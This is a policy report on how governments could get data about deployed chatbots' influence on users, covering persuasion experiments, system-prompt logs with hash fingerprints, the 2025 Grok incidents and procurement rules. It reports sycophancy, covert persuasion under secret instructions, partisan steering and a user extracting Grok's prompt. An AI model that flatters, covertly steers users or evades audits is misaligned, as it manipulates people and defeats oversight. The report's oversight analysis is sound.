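# Government access to data on how deployed AI systems influence their users

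## What governments want to know and who holds the data

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. People use them for work and schoolwork. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes people also confiding health symptoms, money worries and moments of acute distress. In a March 2026 poll cited in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), 39 percent of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics at least rarely.

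Officials responsible for elections, public health or consumer protection want to know whether conversations with AI systems change people for the worse, how often, and who is responsible. They can see very little of the evidence. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), stressed that posts on a social network often leave a public trace, whereas chatbot conversations take place in private. Providers, the companies that develop the models or run the services, hold most of the relevant records. Operators, businesses that build their own products on a provider's model, hold some. These records of what a released AI system does are called behaviour data.

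### Forms of influence risk

Influence risk is the risk that an AI system changes what people believe, feel or do in ways that harm them or public life, whether or not by design. The definition requires harm because influence is ordinary and often welcome, as when a good argument changes someone's mind. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the word "manipulation" only for influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly distinguishes reasons a person can consciously evaluate from pressure that bypasses scrutiny. The distinction is sound but hard for an investigator to apply, because a transcript seldom shows the purpose behind the words. Evidence of purpose, if it exists, is in instructions and training records.

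The form of influence that most worries election authorities is political persuasion, in which a chatbot's replies shift users' views of parties, candidates or policies, whether or not anyone intends it. Shortly before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established voting aids in *AP warns* (2025). The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even when the test user's views matched theirs exactly. The authority blamed unverifiable training data and faulty information from the web. The comparison doesn't show how far such advice moves actual voters, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth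 AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured only a small shift from covert persuasion in everyday use.

Sycophancy, or flattery that confirms false beliefs, comes partly from training. Companies commonly have people rate a model's replies and then adjust the model toward the replies that scored well. Because people tend to like agreement, the ratings can favor it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this method may reward models for manipulating users. The damage can build up slowly, as when a user with a delusional idea gets twenty mildly encouraging replies, none alarming on its own.

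Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that harms the user. The evidence here is thinner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the research, describes the risks as plausible and notes that few studies have followed adolescents over time. It concludes, more cautiously, that dependence may magnify other harms, because people give more weight to bad advice from a trusted confidant than to the same advice from an impersonal tool. Dependence is therefore relevant even to an official who cares only about politics.

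Deliberate steering differs from the other forms in its cause, and it can work through any of them. A provider or operator may instruct an assistant to push a view. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, so blatantly that users noticed at once. Outsiders can also try to steer chatbots, and Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about campaigns that shape web content so that chatbots will pick it up. Such campaigns leave no trace in the provider's instructions, so an investigator would have to look at the sources that the replies draw on.

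### How a reply comes about

Four things shape most replies, and each leaves a different record.

The provider first trains the model on a large body of text, then adjusts it with ratings and examples of good answers. Training leaves behind the training data, the guidelines for raters and a series of dated model versions, nearly all of which are held inside the company.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually cannot see. It may set a tone, forbid a topic or tell the model how to handle political questions. The record is a short text and, if the company keeps old versions, a dated history of edits. Operators write system prompts for their own products, so the AI provider's own prompt may explain nothing about how a bank's or a newspaper's assistant behaves.

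Many services also add memory, which carries over information about the user from earlier conversations. According to Metaxa and Engler, OpenAI's introduction of memory in 2024 was a turning point, and most large rivals followed. Memory builds a profile of each user, with details such as name, job, location and preferences, and updates it as the user keeps talking.

The user's message comes last. The model then produces a reply, sometimes after a web search, and separate filters may block or alter the input or output. The conversation log records the exchange itself. According to Nicholas, the accompanying metadata can include the time, the system version, errors, refusals, usage policy violations and whether the user asked for a new answer.

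A slanted reply can have any of several sources, and an investigator can rarely tell which from the log alone. To find it, they have to compare the time and version recorded with the conversation to the provider's record of changes. The same model often words its answer differently when given the same input, so one odd reply proves little.

### Five kinds of behaviour data

The records fall into five kinds, which differ a good deal in how much they expose the people who use the service.

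| Kind | What it contains | Who holds it | What it reveals about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Standing instructions and, ideally, the dates of changes | The provider; the operator for its own product | Normally nothing |
| Test results | Replies to questions that testers wrote | Whoever ran the test: provider, authority or researcher | Nothing, unless real users' accounts take part |
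| Aggregate statistics | Counts or rates over many conversations | The provider | Little, if the groups are large |
| Conversation text | Messages and replies, often with metadata | The provider, sometimes the operator; users hold their own | Potentially anything a person has typed |
| Incident reports | An account of a particular harm and the response to it | The provider and any authority that receives the report | Few people, but sometimes in great detail |

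Test results are the kind of data a government can most easily produce for itself, as the Dutch authority did without any user data. Companies also run their own tests. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes an evaluation of political bias in its models, and Anthropic published *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) in April, ahead of the US midterm elections. Because a company that writes the questions also decides what counts as neutral, an authority has good reason to ask for the questions and scoring rules along with the scores.

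Aggregate statistics are mostly harmless, but a person or a machine must go through the conversations to produce them. In Anthropic's system, a researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the software groups the answers. Anthropic drops groups that fall below a minimum number of conversations or accounts, and the researcher receives only descriptions, counts and percentages. This protects users, but a badly worded question can produce misleading categories that are hard to catch because no outsider can read the conversations behind them.

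Conversation text is the most informative source and the most dangerous to share. Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five providers train on consumer chats by default and reserve the right to have people look at conversations, so these chats are not completely secret to begin with. But unlike a company reviewer, a state can open a criminal investigation or deport someone, so a user's acceptance of the company's terms is weak evidence of what they would accept from a government. The text also doesn't always show what happened. In an example from Nicholas, a user who asks for an email requesting an unpaid payment might be a fraudster or someone in an awkward situation with an acquaintance.

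Incident reports start from a known harm and work backwards. In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to help keep a Republican out of a mayoral run-off. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a rival on the left. The public knows about this exchange because the voter told a reporter. The story could not show whether other voters got the same advice, and an authority that learned of influence only through such accounts would know only about the cases people complained of.

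In August 2024 Nicholas could find no major AI company that had publicly shared conversation logs with outside researchers, and he set out three ways to widen access. Users could donate their chat histories, which raises few privacy problems but attracts an unrepresentative group. Companies could publish usage reports with statistics on sensitive areas such as health and elections, although they might shape those reports to suit themselves. Or they could give researchers direct access to logs, perhaps in a secure environment or by running searches on the researchers' behalf. He thought this last option was the most informative and the riskiest, and doubted that existing privacy techniques were good enough.

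Parts of that programme now exist. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations, using roughly 250,000 conversations per group and producing only aggregate results. Anthropic believes this was the first arrangement of its kind and reports that it was slow and costly to run. The European Commission has also placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

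### Why tests before release are not enough

Tests before release catch crude faults without exposing any users, but they miss much of the influence risk, so a government cannot rely on test results alone.

One reason is the length of conversations. A model can harm a frightened user by agreeing with them forty times, even if each reply is acceptable on its own, and a test that scores single replies will pass that model. Testers can simulate long conversations, but they have to guess how real users behave in them.

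Large tests also usually go through the programming interface, or API, which lets software send questions directly to the model, because testing through the app is slow and expensive. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, notes that the public does not use this version, and that the app may add filters and a system prompt that greatly change the output. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that a model's score through the API may not match its score through the app.

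Personalisation widens the gap. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterms, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races put the same political questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Two AI models from different companies rated each answer's slant without being given the memory setting. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, a small effect from a preliminary analysis of a small sample. The raters found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. A test with a blank account would have missed it, because the account would have had no memory to draw on.

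The last difficulty is that the product keeps changing after the test. Providers announce many new models but can also adjust a model, a filter or a system prompt without announcing it. AI Watchman, a monitoring project that Metaxa and Engler help run, puts the same questions to chatbots every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, the project measured a rise in the rate at which GPT-5 refused prompts about abortion. The rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler say that such data cannot establish a cause, but a test done before the model's release would not have detected the change.

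### The election question

One question brings most of these problems together: did an update make an assistant favour one party in the month before an election?

It is hard to tell whether an update has changed an assistant's answers about a candidate. "Update" might mean a new model, a new line in the system prompt, a different filter or a change to how memory works. The answers also ought to change during a campaign, because candidates do and say new things. To account for this, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should depend on campaign events from questions whose answers should stay much the same. If answers to the stable questions shift overnight, the cause is probably a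 change to the system rather than news. They found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts. Some of the shifts coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. Outsiders can't get much further without the provider's record of changes.

If that record shows an edit to the system prompt on the day the answers changed, an authority could run the old and new prompts on the same model and compare the replies, without learning anything about any user. To find out how many people the change reached, it would also need counts of election conversations before and after the edit. It has a reason to ask for the text of conversations only if the slant appears to depend on memory or on long exchanges, which outside tests reproduce badly.

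Even leaving privacy aside, starting by collecting the text of conversations would be inefficient for an investigator. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, in which about 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. At those rates, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 51 on elections or voting and one request for a voting recommendation. The authority would also have collected more than 9,900 conversations about other things.

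The working rule is therefore to use the least intrusive source that answers the question. A provider cannot satisfy this rule with a usage report that leaves the question open, and an authority that asks for conversations should be able to explain what it could not learn from the prompts, tests and counts. None of the five kinds of data can show whether the update changed any votes unless there is also separate research on voters.

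The rule creates a timing problem. Metaxa and Engler point out that nobody can find out afterwards what a chatbot would have answered last month to a question that nobody asked it then. An authority that begins with the system prompts in December and discovers in February that it needs October's conversations may find that the provider has deleted them. The rule limits what officials read, but it may still require a provider to keep some records that no official will ever open. Keeping them carries its own risks, since stored conversations can leak and users who delete a chat expect it to be gone.

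## System prompts and records of changes to the model

The system prompt is the least intrusive source for an investigator to examine. It is written in ordinary prose, so an official can read it without technical training, and it is the closest thing to a record of what the company wanted. An official may find instructions in it to distrust certain sources or treat a contested claim as settled. But models follow instructions unevenly, and a mild sentence sometimes has a large effect that nobody intended, so the official has to run the prompt to learn what it does.

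Access to system prompts raises almost no privacy problem, because the company writes them before any user has typed anything. The exception is a prompt that software has filled in for one person's conversation, which may include information the service has stored about that person. The prompts that xAI released in May 2025, which Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* reposted, are templates in which a passage on web search or memory appears only if the user has that feature. An authority should therefore ask for the templates and not the filled-in copies.

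### Grok in 2025

Three incidents at xAI between February and July 2025 show that outsiders can learn a lot from a system prompt, but that a published prompt can easily mislead them.

In February a user of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok who spread the most disinformation there and told it to print all the instructions behind its answer. According to eWeek, the list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the order was genuine. Fortune (2025) reported that he said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and xAI removed the line after users complained. The discovery depended on xAI's choice not to hide its prompts. Asking a chatbot for its instructions is otherwise unreliable, since a company can tell the model to refuse and a model can invent instructions,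 so Babuschkin's confirmation was needed to establish that the order was real.

Grok gave the "white genocide" replies in May, and this time users inferred from the bot's strange behaviour that something had changed. On 16 May, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May (The Decoder, 2025). The company's statement, which IT-Online reproduced, described the change only as directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved. Grok had also been questioning the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder found no clarification from xAI on whether the same edit was responsible.

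xAI then began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a dated history of edits. It promised that the public could review every change.

The promise failed in July. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) discusses this instruction alongside the antisemitic posts that followed. Another new line told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes users' objections to it. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". To anyone reading the public history, the new instructions were the obvious explanation.

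xAI gave a different explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had brought deprecated instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The company insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quoted. The instructions it blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* recorded. The software developer Simon Willison looked for that wording in the published history and did not find it. xAI had been copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to make the public copy update automatically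 whenever a new prompt went live.

Musk complicated the account further on 12 July, when he wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations may be partly right, since old instructions could have drawn out tendencies that the model picked up in training. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

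The public record has just as little evidence about motive. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* described long-standing suspicion that Musk or his lieutenants meddled with Grok's politics, but noted that Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. xAI attributed the February and May changes to people acting without approval, which may be true, but outsiders have no evidence for it beyond the company's statements.

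### Publication, filing and purchase

A government can rely on what companies publish, require them to file prompts confidentially, or make disclosure a condition of its own purchases.

Published prompts get the most readers, and one reader caught the gap in xAI's history at no cost to any government. But the company chooses what to publish. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported that Anthropic started with release notes for the prompts in Claude's web and mobile apps. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. A voter who asks about a candidate with search on may get an assistant with different instructions. OpenAI and Google prompts circulate through unofficial collections such as *System Prompts Leaks*, but outsiders cannot confirm that a leaked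 text is complete or current.

In a confidential filing, the company would send a regulator the full text, including passages it keeps from the public because they would help people get around safeguards or help competitors copy a product. The regulator could compare companies and review past filings after a complaint. However, nobody could check the regulator's work, and an agency without engineers would probably notice less in the prompts than one attentive blogger would. There is also a political risk, because an official who reads an assistant's instructions on abortion a month before an election can press the company to rewrite them. This is harder, though still possible, if companies file after each change and the regulator has no power of approval.

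Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), told US agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, so it can hand over test results and withhold the prompt.

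The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) then set out what agencies must request. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, summaries of the model's training and known risks, user guides and a channel for complaints. System prompts appear only in an optional "enhanced" tier, for agencies that decide they need more. That tier also covers content filters, bias tests and any prompts or extra training that a reseller has added. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

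The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains the resulting contract clause that comes closest to requiring a change log. On request, the contractor must provide "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour, so a summary might be enough. The contractor must also give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content-moderation settings, if they are reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. This list does not name system prompts, although changing them is the quickest way to alter an assistant's politics. A lawyer could argue that a prompt is a safety policy.

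In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft clause that listed system prompts, fine-tuning, training data and retrieved documents as ways ideology can enter a model. It would have required 30 days' notice of planned material changes (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Industry objected, and the version issued around the start of October mostly drops the neutrality wording and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias. Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days, so a company would not have to report a change that it believes made its assistant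 fairer.

Purchasing rules apply only to what the government buys. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes a clause for contracts in which government data passes through the model. The clause does not cover the free app on a voter's phone, which may run under a different system prompt. For influence on the public, these rules are mainly useful as a source of tested wording.

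### What the prompt leaves out

Training can change how an assistant behaves while its system prompt stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users, came largely from training. Training can also make part of a prompt unnecessary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it deleted a clarification about Trump's presidency from the app's prompt because the model's newer training data covered the subject, according to a summary on daily.dev. Someone comparing only the two prompts could mistake this for a political decision. More worryingly, a company could train a slant into a model and then publish a prompt that shows no sign of it.

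Filters need not appear in the system prompt either. During the July incident, xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X (Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025)). *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Musk's Grok Bot would draw on models from other companies, so a product's name may not identify the model that wrote an answer.

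Operators' instructions are the largest gap in the published record, since Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to its API. An operator may regard a prompt it has spent months adjusting as a trade secret. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's June draft defined a category of "integrators", who adapt a model through system prompts among other means, but exempted trade secrets, source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from disclosure. If a prompt qualifies as a trade secret, the exemption could prevent disclosure of the most useful document.

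If a service has memory, the template shows what the company told the model to do with a user's history, but not the history or its effect. The same is true of other personalisation. The prompt may reveal even less about advertising. If separate software picks a sponsored message for each conversation, the prompt might contain only a line on how to present it, and the evidence on who saw which message would be in the advertising system.

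### A filing that would cover more

A better filing would record changes to the whole service, each with a date and time. It could have five entries.

| Entry | What the provider files | What an authority can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt version | The full template for each product, with its switches and the times it went live and came down | Which instructions applied on a given day |
| Other changes | New or adjusted models, filters, memory features, search sources and advertising rules, with the maker of each model | Whether something besides the prompt changed |
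| Reason and approval | A sentence on the purpose and the role of the person who approved it | Whether the company intended the change |
| Reach | The countries and the share of conversations affected | How many people the change could have influenced |
| Fingerprint | A short code computed from each text or model file | Whether the filed version is the one in use |

Providers often test several system prompts at once on small groups of users, so staff could not keep a log of changes by hand. The software that deploys each change would have to record it, which is the remedy Willison proposed for xAI.

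The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string. If someone alters a comma, the string is entirely different, and in practice nobody can construct a second text that matches the first one's string. The provider files its prompt, and the regulator computes the fingerprint. Each time the service answers a user, the provider's server computes the fingerprint of the instructions it used and stores it with the time. The regulator then asks for a daily count of conversations under each fingerprint. If one matches no filed text, the regulator can tell, without reading any conversations, that the service has been running instructions the provider did not file.

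The point at which the server calculates the fingerprint is critical. In July 2025, xAI's stored prompt file could have matched its public copy while code elsewhere added the old instructions. A fingerprint of the file would have missed this, but a fingerprint of the instructions that reached the model would have revealed it within the first hour if anyone had been checking.

The finished system prompt may contain the date, the user's name or their saved memories, so fingerprinting all of it could give every conversation a different fingerprint. The server can instead fingerprint the fixed passages and, for each variable passage, record only its presence, its length and the program that supplied it. A variable passage could still contain steering text, so a regulator would need to occasionally inspect the programs that supply these passages.

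Fingerprints can also ease the trade-secret dispute. An operator could keep its prompt and file only the fingerprint after each edit. If a complaint arrives months later, the authority can demand the text and check it against the fingerprint, so the operator cannot substitute a cleaner version. Because someone could guess a short edit and test the guess against the fingerprint, the operator should add a random string to the text before calculating the fingerprint and keep the string with the text. Fingerprints can also identify versions of a model without revealing anything useful about its weights, which the 2025 order was meant to shield from disclosure.

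All this assumes that the provider logs the prompt it actually uses. A provider could instead store the fingerprint of the filed prompt while using another. An authority can make such cheating riskier by asking political questions through its own ordinary accounts, demanding the log entries for those exchanges, and comparing the answers with what the filed prompt and model produce. Because replies vary, this would catch a strong slant more reliably than a faint one. Engineers who inspect the live system would be better at detecting cheating, but inspections would be more expensive for both the authority and the provider.

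### The log in an election month

Suppose an assistant's answers to stable political questions start to favour one party on 14 October. An investigator can use the log to list everything that changed that day. If the provider replaced both the prompt and the model, the investigator can test each prompt with each model. If the slant appears only with the new prompt, whichever model runs it, the prompt is the likely cause. This test works only if the provider can still run the old model, so a filing rule should require providers to keep retired versions usable for some months after the vote.

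The log is also better than outside tests at detecting brief changes. The July instructions were live for 16 hours, and a monitoring project that tests the model once a week could easily miss them. Counts of conversations by fingerprint would show how many took place under those instructions and, if the provider breaks the counts down by topic and country, roughly how many concerned the election.

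The stated reason for a change helps an investigator judge intent, but it is the company's own account. It is more useful when the investigator can compare it with the approval entry and with internal messages from the same day. If an edit logged as "shorter answers" also removed criticism of one candidate, the removal may have been accidental. Three such edits in a month, all helping the same party, would justify demanding the messages.

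Sometimes the answers will change on a day when the log records no change. If every fingerprint matches a filed version, the most likely remaining causes are the news, the web pages the assistant searched, or its saved memories of users. An investigator can test for the effect of memory by repeating the Algorithms+Elections Project's comparison of answers with the memory feature on and off.

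## Test results on persuasion and manipulation

An investigator can learn from a log that new instructions went live on 14 October, but not how those instructions change the assistant's answers or how the answers affect readers. Tests can address both questions with little or no user data. An authority can question a system through ordinary accounts to see how it answers, or a provider can rerun old conversations through a new model. Researchers run experiments on volunteers to learn how the answers affect people.

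### How an experiment measures persuasion

Persuasion experiments work much like drug trials. Researchers ask volunteers how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposal to raise a tax, on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The treatment group talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, and the control group talks to a chatbot about a nonpolitical topic. Everyone then rates their agreement again.

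The effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers at the end. Participants are randomly assigned to the persuasive chatbot, so the groups should start out alike, and anything that affects everyone, such as the day's news or answering the same question twice, cancels out. If the treatment group ends at 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 points. Most people may have moved a little without crossing the midpoint, so this does not mean that 9 percent changed sides. A follow-up survey weeks later shows how much of the shift has lasted.

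The design measures how much a chatbot persuades people, but not how it does so. A chatbot that persuades people with sound evidence can score the same as one that invents facts, so researchers who want to identify manipulation also have to examine what the chatbot wrote.

### What the large experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and, in the average condition, moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. A 200-word AI-written message moved people much less. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation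 with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Giving the chatbot personal information about the user added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Telling it to supply facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. The researchers also found a 3.5-point difference between two releases of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size, and attributed it to changes in OpenAI's training. A regulator that requests test results therefore needs the exact model version and the testers' instructions to make much use of them.

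The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. Professional fact-checkers helped validate the automated accuracy ratings. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was instructed to use information, against 78 percent under other instructions. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become significantly more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

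*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, but AI still shifted people's opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

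A chatbot's effect on users' opinions can differ from its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign a real petition after a conversation. Participants who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in one study and 19.7 points more likely in the other. The chatbots and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. An authority that receives only opinion scores would therefore learn little about a chatbot's ability to get one party's supporters to vote.

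Researchers can also compare companies' models without the companies' help. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) randomly assigned participants in August 2025 to chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, or to a placebo. For the topic of immigration, another group watched a short video of a human advocate. Models in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family tended to be the most persuasive. A government could commission the same comparison for each new model, using access that any customer can buy.

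### From paid volunteers to millions of users

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a political conversation, but Velez and colleagues let people choose what to talk about. They built an assistant with web search and a phone app, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups for another eight weeks. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

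The secret campaign did poorly partly because it reached few people. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added suggested questions and an economic news story to the app. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. The message was also weak for those it did reach. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. Participants also rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

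Velez and colleagues treated support for a monthly payment as a vote on a ballot proposal and estimated a shift of 1 percentage point from the secret campaign and 21 from the open conversation. As a rough calculation, suppose 10 million voters use one assistant. The secret campaign would shift 100,000 votes, with a statistical uncertainty range from 160,000 votes in the wrong direction to 370,000 in the intended one. If instead one user in a hundred had the open conversation, it would shift 21,000 votes among those 100,000 people. Either total could decide a close race, though the calculation doesn't account for the effect fading before polling day or a rival assistant pushing the other way.

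The field experiment's result may not hold for users who raise politics themselves. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A voter who asks an assistant about a Senate candidate likewise gives it an opportunity to persuade that the secret campaign usually lacked. Few people ask, and those who do are probably politically engaged, with views that are hard to change. The field experiment also did not include a model trained to persuade, which a determined company could develop.

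### What governments receive

Of the three governments discussed here, only the European Union is known to have testing arrangements that explicitly cover manipulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and reduce the risk if they judge it unacceptable. They report the assessment to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, before they put a model on the EU market.

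The AI Office receives the company's own judgement, supported by tests that the company selected. The Office can legally demand more, but unless it does, it may not learn about tests that the company ran and left out.

The UK government has produced much of the best public evidence, since its AI Security Institute helped run the Hackenburg experiments. But the institute depends on companies' goodwill for early access to models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute can still run persuasion experiments on models already on sale, but by then the public is using them.

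The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for early access to AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to models above a set threshold for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quoted a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

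The threshold concerns hacking, and the order's published testing terms do not require anyone to measure persuasion. It is hard to check what happens in practice, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*). The NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The administration later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Secrecy is easier to justify for a benchmark of cyberattacks than for a test of political slant, where publication lets voters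 and rival parties check the scoring.

Companies' own safety frameworks determine much of what they test before any government asks. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated persuasion risk from low to critical, alongside the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought persuasion might now become a wider societal and regulatory matter instead of a core risk category. The removal matters to regulators because they can request a score from a framework with levels, whereas misuse investigations produce evidence only about the people OpenAI catches.

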